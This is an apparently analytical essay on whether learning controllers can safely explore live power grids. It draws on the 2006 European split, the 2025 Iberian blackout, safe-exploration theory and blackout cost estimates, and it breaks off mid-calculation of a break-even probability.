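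The dispatchers coupled the busbars at 22:10:11, and the relay at Wehrendorf tripped the line two seconds later. Lines in Germany, Austria, Hungary and Croatia then tripped one after another, and by 22:10:29 the European grid had split into three. The western part had lost about 9,000 MW of imports, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Automatic equipment and, to a small extent, operators cut off about 17,000 MW of demand. The cut had to be nearly twice the size of the lost imports because about 10,900 MW of generation in the west also disconnected. More than 15 million households across Europe lost power. The north-eastern part had too much generation, and its frequency peaked at about 51.4 hertz.

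UCTE decided that the coupling "cannot be considered as a cause of the disturbance", because the grid was already insecure when the dispatchers acted. This seems right, since another line fault or a slightly larger flow could have started the same cascade. The opening at 21:39 therefore better illustrates the risk of exploring on a live grid. It was a planned action that had gone well before, and the line did not trip until half an hour later, so a controller rewarded for avoiding present overloads would have recorded the opening as a success.

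Earlier openings would have misled such a controller too, because the same action in previous years had been taken on a different grid. On 4 November, construction was under way at a substation in Borken, and its temporary layout blocked an east–west route that is normally available.

Intuition can be a poor guide to switching, since professional dispatchers got even the direction of the coupling's effect wrong. German law and E.ON Netz's procedures put switching ahead of paying power plants to change their output, because switching is free. That is also one reason switching is an attractive task for learning controllers.

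### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the Iberian blackout, switching did what the operators wanted but also had a side effect. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the successor to UCTE, investigated the blackout and published its final report in March 2026.

Two oscillations appeared in the half hour before the collapse. The first, at 0.63 hertz, began at 12:03, and the panel traced it to power electronics in southern Spain. The second, at 0.2 hertz, began at 12:19 and was a known mode in which large parts of the European grid swing against each other. Spanish and French operators had a common protocol for such cases. According to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, they reduced exports from Spain to France, and operators in Spain connected 11 more lines. EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the electricity industry, notes that the operators also switched a direct-current link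 between the two countries to a fixed power. These measures raised damping from near zero to about 6% in the first episode and 4% in the second.

The measures that operators took against the oscillations also raised the voltage. Each line they connected produced reactive power, and lower exports reduced the current on the lines, so the lines consumed less of it. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the measures as "naturally leading to voltage increase", although the voltage stayed within its operating range. By 12:32, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts. The grid collapsed within the next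 minute and a half.

| Time | Event | Generation reduced or lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
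| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |

The renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When they cut output by 500 MW, they absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, by Albustami and Taha's estimate, and the voltage rose. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and other plants disconnected too.

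At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to connect the rest by hand. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Automatic equipment cut off customers as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation, and removing demand where voltage is already high raises it further.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much the measures against the oscillations contributed to the blackout. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues write that connecting the lines worsened the overvoltage that eventually led to it, and *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, makes a similar point. The panel's report, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), gives the measures a smaller part and blames a combination of many factors, including weak voltage control and rapid reductions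 in output. The voltage was also still acceptable ten minutes after the second oscillation ended. The measures probably used up margin that the grid later needed but did not cause the collapse by themselves. Leaving the oscillations alone would have been risky too, as 1996 showed.

People made the decisions in both events, so neither is direct evidence of how a learning controller would behave. Only the coupling at Landesbergen resembles exploration, because the dispatchers took an action whose effect they did not know. It shows that such an action can set off a cascade within seconds when the grid is already weak. The Iberian measures were established practice, so they are weaker evidence about untested actions, but they show that an action can achieve what operators intended and still leave the grid more exposed to the next disturbance. An agent rewarded only for damping oscillations would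 have learned to repeat those measures.

### Why spare margin is not enough

The best objection to drawing conclusions from blackouts is that most switching does no harm. Operators open lines all the time, and investigators write long reports only about the rare cases that end badly. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion should also survive the loss of any single line, whether lightning or a learning controller takes it out.

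In one of Venkatasubramanian and colleagues' models of the western North American grid, based on its actual state on 2 April 2026, opening two 500-kilovolt lines in California reduced damping from 8.6% to 7.2%, a harmless change. Four days later, on the eastern grid, opening a 500-kilovolt line for maintenance set off voltage oscillations over a wide area. The likely cause was an interaction between the controllers of nearby solar plants and a grid that had become too weak for them. Nobody seems to have expected the oscillations, but they died out when the line went back into service.

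The three-line example also supports the objection if the city needs only 1,000 MW. Opening A then leaves B and C with 500 MW each, exactly C's limit, so nothing trips. But no margin remains, and if lightning then takes out B, C has to carry twice its limit. An operator would not normally open another line before restoring the margin, but an exploring controller might. At ε = 0.05 and one decision every five minutes, about one half-hour in 30 would contain two or more random actions, which is more than once a day.

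Small risks also add up over a training run. If only one random switching action in 10,000 started a cascade, an agent that took 14 random actions a day would start one about every two years.

The risk also depends on how much power the lines are carrying. In a standard four-generator test system, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues compared two parallel lines with four. The two extra lines changed damping by less than half a percentage point when the lines carried about 85 MW in total, and by nearly four points at about 500 MW. Losing them would therefore affect damping about eight times as much in a busy hour as in a quiet one. Agents that stay idle until a line nears its rating would make most of their trials in busy hours.

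It can also be hard to tell a harmless action from a dangerous one. In a model of the western grid that reproduces the 1996 blackout, the same researchers opened each of three parallel lines between Oregon and California in turn. Opening either of the first two reduced damping from 4.8% to about 2%. Opening the third reduced it to −4.1%, and when damping is negative, oscillations grow until something trips. An agent that had tried the first two lines would have had little reason to expect this from the third.

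An N-1 check depends on operators knowing how their protection is set, and they sometimes don't. In 2006, the two ends of one line had different relay settings. In 2025, the transmission voltage near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer tripped, below the usual European limit of 420. The relays that disconnect such plants often measure the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it can be higher relative to its nominal value. If a transformer steps 380 kilovolts down to 220, 417.9 kilovolts on the higher side becomes 241.9 on the lower side. That is just under 10% above nominal, so a relay set to trip at 10% would be about to act while the control room saw nothing wrong. The panel also found that some plants had lower trip settings than the rules allowed, and that some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. A shield for a learning controller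 would make the same errors if it relied on the same data.

Opening one switch inside a substation can be enough to black out a region. On 8 January 2021, a relay opened the connection between two busbars at Ernestinovo in Croatia, according to ENTSO-E's preliminary findings, reported by Serbia Energy. Further outages quickly followed and split continental Europe's grid in two. Separating busbars is a standard move that agents learn in grid simulators, though no controller chose it at Ernestinovo.

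Operators on the same grid also share the N-1 margin. In 2006, RWE's calculation correctly showed that its own network was secure, but it did not cover faults in E.ON Netz's network. Learning controllers run by different operators would have the same gap in their safety checks. If ten of them each explored at ε = 0.05 and made a decision every five minutes, two or more would take a random action in the same interval about 25 times a day. Each might have verified that its own action was safe assuming no other controller was exploring.

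These replies do not show that every trial on a transmission grid is dangerous. Operators routinely take single switching actions on quiet days, with correct relay data and no other experiment under way, and such actions are probably safe. But somebody has to study the grid before each action to know that those conditions hold, and an agent that explores on its own does not do this.

### Distribution grids

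Unlike transmission grids, most distribution grids branch out from a substation like a tree. If a controller overloads a feeder, a fuse or circuit breaker disconnects it, and the customers beyond that point lose power. There is usually no parallel line to pick up the flow and overload in turn. The transmission grid loses only a small amount of demand. A bad trial on one rural feeder might therefore leave a few thousand people without electricity, which is serious but does not threaten the region.

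This changes when many devices on different feeders behave the same way. In 2006, many small plants on distribution grids only had to stay connected down to 49.5 hertz. The frequency in western Europe fell to 49 hertz, and about 60% of the wind generation there disconnected. Minutes later, wind farms reconnected automatically while operators were still trying to stabilize the grid. In 2025, data from manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels or batteries to the grid, showed small rooftop solar systems disconnecting as the voltage rose. Neither grid operators nor distribution companies could monitor or control most of these systems. Together with other effects, the disconnections added about 317 MW to the net demand on Spain's distribution grids in the final minute before the Granada trip.

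These devices weren't learning, but their shared fixed settings had much the same effect as a shared policy. Suppose a company trains one policy and installs it in 500,000 home inverters that each supply 5 kilowatts. If each inverter explores independently and switches off at random 5% of the time, the total loss will stay within a few megawatts of 125 MW, which would barely affect a large grid. A mistake in the shared policy is more dangerous. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a grid, so if the policy wrongly switches inverters off at an unusual frequency, all 500,000 would switch off at once and remove 2,500 MW. That is about as much generation as Spain lost in the 78 seconds before its grid began to lose synchronism.

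A trial on one feeder would not reveal this danger, because a single feeder has too few inverters to affect the frequency. A company could keep the risk of exploration on a distribution grid mostly local by giving new policies to small groups of inverters at a time and capping how much power any one policy controls. A fleet without those limits needs the same kind of study as a large power station.

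## Why a grid cannot be reset after a failed trial

When a cascade brings down a simulated grid, the program loads a starting state, which takes little computation, and training continues almost at once. The learner can recover from the failure, return to exactly the same state, and compare two actions from it. On a real grid, recovery is slow, expensive and uncertain. The grid cannot be returned to exactly the same state, so the learner cannot compare two actions from one starting point.

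### Restarting a dark grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, operators can draw power from a neighbouring grid that is still running. Otherwise they need a *black start*, which uses generators that can start without outside power. These are often in hydroelectric plants, where a battery or a small diesel generator supplies the power to open the water gates and magnetize the main generator.

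The operators then energize a line from that plant to the next power station. Each new section carries almost no load, which raises the voltage, so operators have to connect reactors or some customers to hold it down before continuing.

Customers come back in blocks, because generation has to match demand on this small island of supply too. When operators connect a block of ΔP megawatts, the frequency at first falls at a rate of

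f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, S is the total rating of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their rotation could supply that rating. With H at 4 seconds, a 20 MW block makes the frequency of a 200 MW island fall by about 0.6 hertz per second. On a grid of 30,000 MW the same block would cause a fall of 0.004 hertz per second, which nobody would notice. Operators also cannot be sure how large a block is. Fridges and heaters normally run at different times, but after a long outage they all start together, so a district may draw far more power than it did before.

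Finally, operators join the islands. Before closing a breaker between two islands, they must match the frequency, the voltage and the timing of the alternating current on both sides. A large mismatch sends a surge through the breaker and can damage generators.

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 required all of this. It began when generators disconnected because of high voltage. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the electricity the two countries were using. ENTSO-E (2025) published the main steps of the restoration, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish transmission operator, reported when nearly all demand was back.

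| Local time | Step | Time since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | First 400-kilovolt line from France to Spain back in service | 11 minutes |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco to Spain back in service | 31 minutes |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydro plants begin black starts | 1 hour |
| 13:35 | Eastern link from France back in service | 1 hour |
| 16:11 | One Portuguese black-start plant succeeds after failed attempts | 3 hours 38 minutes |
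| 17:26 | The other Portuguese black-start plant succeeds | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal back in service | 6 hours |
| 21:35 | Southern 400-kilovolt line between Spain and Portugal back in service | 9 hours |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid fully restored | 11 hours 49 minutes |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid fully restored | 15 hours 27 minutes |
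| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored | 18 hours 27 minutes |

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) explains that Spain began restoring its grid with power from France and Morocco, then added black starts, in which plants start without outside power. Portugal had to begin with two of its own plants because its only neighbour on land had also lost power. How quickly a grid recovers therefore depends partly on how far the cascade spread. If a failed trial blacked out both Spain and France, Spain would lose its quickest source of outside power.

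Restoration can fail. According to Power Magazine, black starts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalucía and several other parts of Spain, and operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. Some units would not start, and telephone systems failed at power plants and distribution companies. Some electrical islands were unstable because operators could not control the renewable generation in them. The expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years.

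The grid would have to recover many times during a training run. RL2Grid runs 20,000 steps before learning begins, and about 1,500 failures can be expected in that time. If each recovery took 16 hours, the recoveries alone would take 1,000 days. Most of these failures would be much smaller than the Iberian one, but even at one hour each, the recoveries would take 62 days, nearly as long as the steps themselves.

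### Damage that stays

Restoring the supply does not undo what happened in the meantime. Relays often keep blackouts much shorter by disconnecting most equipment before it is damaged, but they do not always act in time. High voltage can break down the insulation inside a large transformer, and a replacement can take more than a year because manufacturers build them to order.

A blackout can also harm people in ways that restoring power does not reverse. A patient whose home ventilator stops may die long before the power returns. In Spain and Portugal, the blackout also put people without electrical equipment of their own at risk by disrupting railways, traffic signals and telecommunications.

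If a learning controller blacked out a region, the operator would probably disconnect the controller, and it would learn nothing more from that grid. In a simulator, the controller can run another episode and use what it learned from the failure.

### No situation comes back

When Spain finished restoring its grid by 04:00 on 29 April, the grid was in a different state from the one before the collapse. It had collapsed at lunchtime on a sunny Monday, when there was a great deal of solar power, and now it was night. Waiting for the next sunny Monday would not have recreated the earlier state, which also included the output of every generator, the position of every switch, the maintenance under way and the behaviour of many rooftop solar systems that nobody was measuring.

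A grid is unlikely to return to exactly the same state. Suppose an agent observes only 20 lines and sorts the loading of each into five bands. There are then 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. At one observation every five minutes, seeing each of them once would take about 900 million years. Many would never occur, because neighbouring lines tend to be heavily loaded at the same time, but this rough count also leaves out nearly everything else about the grid.

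Agents do not need exact repeats if they can learn from similar situations, as grid operators do every day. But to do this, an agent must account for the differences that matter. For example, someone who compared E.ON Netz's openings of the line over the Ems only by the flow on that line would have missed the temporary layout at Borken.

### The action not taken

A simulator can save a state, try one action, then return to that state and try another. The AlphaZero agent in Zetto and colleagues' comparison depends on this ability. The operator of a real grid cannot go back, and so sees only the result of the action taken.

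Because a grid cannot be reset, it is hard to learn even from a failure. After the 2006 disturbance, investigators needed a simulation to find out that coupling the busbars had increased the current instead of reducing it. According to Power Magazine, the panel on the Iberian blackout recommended that operators create a common model of the grid's state immediately after any major event, so that they can run simulations from that point.

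When nobody can repeat a situation, experimenters usually average over many trials instead. On a power grid, that can take hundreds of trials. Suppose two switching actions differ by one percentage point in their effect on line loading, while weather and demand make the loading vary with a standard deviation of ten points. An experimenter would need about 800 trials of each action before the difference was twice its standard error. In a deterministic simulator, one trial of each from the same saved state would be enough to measure it. Correcting for measured weather and demand helps a lot. If it reduced the unexplained standard deviation to two points, 32 trials of each action would be enough. But an average over ordinary days is a poor guide to a rare, stressed state, where a different action may be better.

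### Traps

In reinforcement learning theory, a *trap* is a state, or a group of states, from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes it could reach before. Much of the theory excludes traps by assuming that a suitable policy can reach every state from every other, usually called *ergodicity*, or by resetting the agent at the start of each episode.

A two-state example shows what goes wrong without either assumption. Suppose a grid is either lit or dark. While it is lit, the agent can keep the present layout, which earns 0.9 per step, or switch to a new one. In world A, the new layout earns 1 per step for as long as the agent uses it. In world B, switching turns the grid dark, and every action from then on earns 0. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it switches.

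An agent that never switches loses 0.1 per step in world A, and one that switches loses 0.9 per step in world B. If the agent chooses at random and switches at some point with probability p, its average long-run loss per step is 0.1 × (1 − p) in world A and 0.9 × p in world B. The best compromise, p = 0.1, still loses 0.09 per step in either world, however long the agent runs. With a reset, the agent could switch once, see the result and lose at most one episode.

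In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call a starker version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. They group the ways around it into three kinds: assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. Prior knowledge would settle the two-state example, because switching would have the higher expected reward if engineers could show that the chance of world B was below 10%.

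Power returned in Spain the next morning, so a blackout is not strictly a trap. A grid might even count as ergodic in a model that recorded only switch positions and power flows. But that assumption does little to protect people. If the agent can recover from every error and is judged only by its average reward over unlimited time, a single 16-hour blackout does not affect its score. People who live through the blackout do not have unlimited time, and some of the harm is permanent.

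### Keeping a way back

One response is to let the agent explore only where it can return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land by switching off. They choose a home state s₀ and imagine recalling the agent at a random time T. An exploring policy is δ-safe if some return policy π_r satisfies

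E[ P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T by following π_r) ] ≥ δ

where S_T is the agent's state at the recall, and the average runs over everything the agent believes the environment might be. On a grid, s₀ could be a layout that meets the N-1 criterion.

The definition requires one return policy that works across the agent's uncertainty, so knowing that a way back exists is not enough. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the way home is certain to be either up or left, but the agent does not know which, so leaving home is unsafe. Similarly, the dispatchers at Landesbergen had to relieve a line without knowing which switching action would do it.

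Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, though it also rules out some safe exploration. Their agent explored simulated Martian terrain more successfully than agents using standard methods, which could get stuck.

The method assumes that the agent starts with a sound belief about how the environment might behave, including how evidence from one state bears on another. Otherwise it could not learn that a state was dangerous before entering it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) makes a related assumption, since its simulated rover, like SafeOpt, starts from what is known to be safe. The guarantee also leaves some risk. If δ is 0.99 and an operator runs 100 independent experiments, each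 with exactly that probability of returning, the chance that at least one fails to return is 63%.

### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that start with very little knowledge. The paper calls an agent asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible given the situation it is then in. This standard is undemanding, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows.

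Even so, such an agent has to keep trying every course of action. However many times it has tried one, the next attempt might bring the highest reward from then on. The agent can never rule this out, because an environment that works this way could look exactly like the real one until that attempt. Suppose that one course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε at 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

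The theorem therefore shows that if no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly the highest reward forever, the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues regard the second outcome as incapacitation. An agent can count as destroyed if, for example, its actions no longer affect anything, as would be true of a controller that an operator has disconnected after a blackout.

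The theorem shows that, even with unlimited time, a controller that starts out unable to exclude any computable environment cannot be guaranteed both to find the best policy eventually and to stay safe while it looks. Power engineers can exclude many environments because they know the physics of electrical networks, and they would accept a controller that never finds the best policy. The theorem therefore does not prove that every learning controller would black out a grid.

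An agent that weighs the risks may sensibly stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe one that gains from trying an unknown action at the start, when the action has a fair chance of succeeding, but should stop trying it after a failure at step 100. They also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves its exploration to a mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. This result assumes a trustworthy mentor and an agent that can do ideal Bayesian reasoning over all computable environments, which no real computer can do.

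### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent whose payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of all payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Repeated small risks lower a product much more than they lower an average. A controller that is 99.99% safe at each five-minute step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps, or about 35 days.

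The agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. It also relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under this assumption, if the agent is in situation x and uses the mentor's action from an earlier situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L · ‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations.

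Even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each of which may require a different action. The agent has to guess in sections where it has never asked for help, and the small risks from these guesses accumulate.

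The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn by standard methods. For that case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows what it has learned and asks the mentor when the situation is unfamiliar. Its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero over time. Their 2025 paper extends this to an agent that also has to earn high reward, never gets a reset and never sees the same state twice. This is the strongest theoretical argument against treating the lack of a reset as decisive.

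The guarantee may take a long time to become useful. For an agent that describes each situation with n numbers, the 2024 bound on questions grows with T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound over ten million steps, or 95 years of five-minute steps, would allow questions on about 7% of steps if n is 1 and 82% if n is 20. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. But a grid has thousands of measurements, so n could be much larger than 20.

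Local generalization is also doubtful for switching. A small increase in current can trip a relay, so L would have to be very large. A mentor in E.ON Netz's control room in 2006, unaware of the relay setting at Wehrendorf, could also have given the wrong answer.

The agent learns from the mentor's knowledge instead of trying actions whose effects nobody knows, and it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. An operator could use such a method to make a controller copy good dispatchers, but the controller would not discover the unfamiliar layouts that make learning attractive.

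### A car that learned without crashing

*Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022) showed that a physical machine can learn without failures or resets. The team trained a one-tenth-scale model racing car with a supervisor that acted as a shield. An episode ended when the supervisor intervened, and the car kept driving. It learned to drive around a track in two laps and about ten minutes, never crashed, and afterwards drove better than an agent trained in simulation.

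The supervisor needed a model of the car, a fallback controller that steered towards the middle of the track, and a precomputed list of safe states. A state counted as safe only if some action led from it to another safe state. Evans and colleagues could compute the list because the car's position and direction take only three numbers. They divided direction into 41 steps. Dividing ten quantities on a power grid into 41 steps each would give more than 13 quadrillion states to check. The car also stopped after every 20 actions to update its policy, and a stationary car is safe. A power grid cannot stop for updates because customers need power continuously.

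### Switches that close again

The most practical objection is that many grid actions are reversible. A controller can close a breaker it has opened or lower a voltage setting it has raised. If every trial could be undone, the lack of a reset would matter much less.

Undoing an action sometimes works, as it did when it ended the oscillations on the eastern North American grid in April 2026. But closing a breaker restores only the breaker's position. Any other lines that tripped while it was open stay open. A battery that discharged during a trial is still empty when the evening peak arrives, and a thermal power station that shut down may need hours to restart. The breaker itself may not be able to close, because the voltages on its two sides can drift so far out of step that closing it would be dangerous.

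Undoing a trial therefore helps only if someone or something notices the problem and reverses the action before lasting harm occurs. After the coupling at Landesbergen, there were two seconds to do this, far too little time for a controller that decides every five minutes. A rule to reverse any action that causes an overload would also not have reversed the earlier opening of the line over the Ems, because that opening caused no overload at first.

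A small change to a voltage setting on a rural feeder can meet this condition if the voltage moves slowly and stays well inside its limits. For a transmission line, operators must use a model of the grid to work out beforehand how quickly the consequences could spread.

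## What a failed trial costs compared with what learning could save

A risk of lasting harm does not settle the matter by itself. Operators take lines out of service for repairs, which leaves the grid a little weaker, because the repairs are worth it. By the same reasoning, live exploration pays if

G > p · C

where G is the money it saves in a year, C is the average cost of a blackout it causes, and p is the probability that it causes one in that year. Regulators and economists have published figures that help to estimate G and C. Nobody has measured p on a real grid, but the inequality shows how small it would have to be.

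### The value of lost load

Economists price outages with the *value of lost load*. EU law defines it as the highest electricity price customers would pay to avoid an outage, in euros per megawatt-hour (MWh). According to the SEM Committee's *Calculation of a single Value of Lost Load within the SEM*, a paper on Ireland's electricity market, the value a country uses to set its reliability standard must come from consumer surveys.

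In Great Britain, the usual estimate of the cost of a power cut is £23,575 per MWh of electricity not supplied, in 2025 prices, from a 2011 study. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, a new survey for the network companies' trade body, gives £23,271. At that rate, an hour without power costs a home that would have used half a kilowatt-hour about £12. *Comparison of reported VOLLs with a benchmark based on macroeconomic data*, from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, gives a benchmark of €12,920 per MWh for Germany.

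These averages need care because they depend on how much electricity customers use as well as how much they mind a power cut. People in the British survey wanted less compensation for a short cut than in 2011, perhaps because they now own more battery-powered devices, but they also used less electricity, so the figure per MWh hardly changed. Customers mind a winter cut more than a summer one, but the winter figure per MWh is lower because they use much more power in winter. NERA suggests that it may be time to stop quoting the value per MWh.

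### What two blackouts cost

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to more than 50 million people, a loss of 61,800 MW of demand. Four days later, Dawn's *Blackout could cost $30bn* (2003) reported initial estimates of over $30 billion. ELCON's *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), a summary by an electricity consumers' group, gives much lower figures. ICF Consulting estimated $7 billion to $10 billion, based on studies of New York's 1977 blackout. Anderson Economic Group estimated $4.5 billion to $8.2 billion, and the US Department of Energy about $6 billion. Manufacturers in Ohio alone put their direct losses at $1.08 billion, with the average plant shut for 36 hours.

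Estimates of Spain's losses from the April 2025 blackout differ by a factor of more than ten. CaixaBank Research used card payments and cash withdrawals, and found that household spending fell by 34% on the day but that people made up over half of the shortfall within two days. It put the total loss at nearly €400 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025). Spain's economy minister gave a preliminary upper limit of €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). The business lobby CEOE estimated €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of GDP. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it also said that some industrial ovens had been damaged and that refineries might need a week or more to resume fully. The highest estimate, €4.5 billion in lost output, appears in The Olive Press' *Spain could suffer over €4 billion in losses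 from historic blackout* (2025).

The value of lost load gives a rough check. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand. If supply returned at a steady pace over 16 hours, customers went without about 205,000 MWh, worth €2.65 billion at the German benchmark. That is well above the bank's and the minister's figures, partly because lost spending does not include the inconvenience of a day without power, or the injuries and deaths.

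### Why rare blackouts dominate the expected loss

C is an average over failures of every size, so it depends on how often a failure grows large. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) found in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* that the sizes of North American blackouts have a heavy tail, meaning that large ones are rare but far more common than a bell curve would imply. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) reported similar patterns in several countries in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*.

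The most detailed version uses records from 1984 to 2006. In it, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, fitted an approximate power law to the larger blackouts:

P(size > s) ∝ s^(−α)

For the western grid, α was 0.98 ± 0.10 when blackout size was measured in megawatts of lost demand. If α is 1, blackouts above 10,000 MW are a tenth as common as those above 1,000 MW.

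Cost rises faster than frequency falls. Large blackouts also last longer, roughly in proportion to the square root of the lost demand, so the energy that customers miss grows with s^1.5. A blackout ten times as large then costs about 32 times as much. The expected loss from blackouts between sizes s₁ and s₂ is

R(s₁, s₂) = ∫ f(s) · s^γ ds, from s₁ to s₂

where f(s) is the probability density of size s, and γ is the cost exponent. With α = 1 and γ = 1.5, this is proportional to √s₂ − √s₁. From 100 to 1,000 MW the difference is 22. From 1,000 MW to the largest western blackout on record, 30,390 MW, it is 143. The large blackouts therefore account for more than six times as much expected loss, despite being much rarer.

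Carreras and colleagues estimated that large blackouts carried about 12 times the risk of medium ones, using the records directly instead of the idealized curve. The ratio falls to less than 3 to 1 if cost grows only in proportion to blackout size, and rises to 55 to 1 if the data include one hypothetical blackout of the whole western grid. They call these figures rough approximations, but large blackouts carried more risk in every version.

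Other researchers agree that blackout sizes have a heavy tail but disagree about its cause. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, doubted the theory that grids evolve towards a critical state in which large cascades are always possible. Expected loss can be calculated from the distribution of blackout sizes alone, whatever causes the heavy tail.

A record of small failures is a poor basis for estimating this kind of risk. The average western blackout above 100 MW was about 1,500 MW, but Carreras and colleagues calculated that the average for a single year would be below 1,000 MW in two years out of three. About one in 45 of these blackouts exceeded 10,000 MW. If failed trials had the same mix of sizes, an operator whose controller had caused 20 of them would have a 64% chance of having seen none that large. An operator who had seen none would probably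 conclude that failures were acceptable.

Failed trials might cause a different mix of small and large blackouts. If operators allowed exploration only on quiet days, large cascades should be rarer. But according to the same paper, some measures against small blackouts make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay. A controller that learned to avoid the frequent small failures could therefore increase the expected loss even as failures became less frequent.

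### What better control could save

When a line is about to overload, operators usually pay power plants on one side of it to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more. This is called *redispatch*. In 2024, EU operators spent €4.3 billion on 60 million MWh of such measures, according to ACER's *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management*. The bill rose to €5.4 billion in 2025, and ACER links a growing share of it since the Iberian blackout to voltage control. In Great Britain, thermal limits on lines cost £1.7 billion in the financial year 2024–25, according to pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain*.

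Those are total costs, and better control could remove only part of them. Germany's regulator breaks its bill down in Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026):

| German congestion cost, 2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Redispatch of conventional power plants | 1,176 |
| Keeping reserve power plants available | 952 |
| Compensation to renewable plants for reducing output | 433 |
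| Running reserve power plants | 407 |
| Trades across borders to relieve lines | 102 |

A controller that found better switching actions could reduce most of these costs, but it would save little on keeping reserve plants available unless operators trusted it enough to close some of them. Excluding reserve plants, the costs it could reduce come to about €2.1 billion a year. Operators already make some of the easiest savings. *Balancing costs*, from the British system operator NESO, lists rerouting power over the grid among the tools that add nothing to consumers' costs. Only savings beyond those operators already make count towards G.

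葉 (2026), in *歐洲電網壅塞年損54億歐元 新技術升級成降電價解方*, reported that the Energy Transitions Commission, an international think tank, has estimated a much larger saving of €6.5 billion a year for Europe. But that saving would come from investing €14 billion to €22 billion in equipment such as line sensors, better conductors and devices that steer power flows. The estimate does not measure what a learning controller could add, and part of the saving is available without one.

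### The break-even probability

Suppose a learning controller cuts Germany's €2.1 billion by 5%, or about €100 million a year. The 5% is an assumption, since no regulator has published such a figure. Suppose also that a regional blackout costs €1.6 billion, CEOE's estimate for Spain. The saving vanishes when

p = G / C = 100 / 1,600 = 6.25% a year

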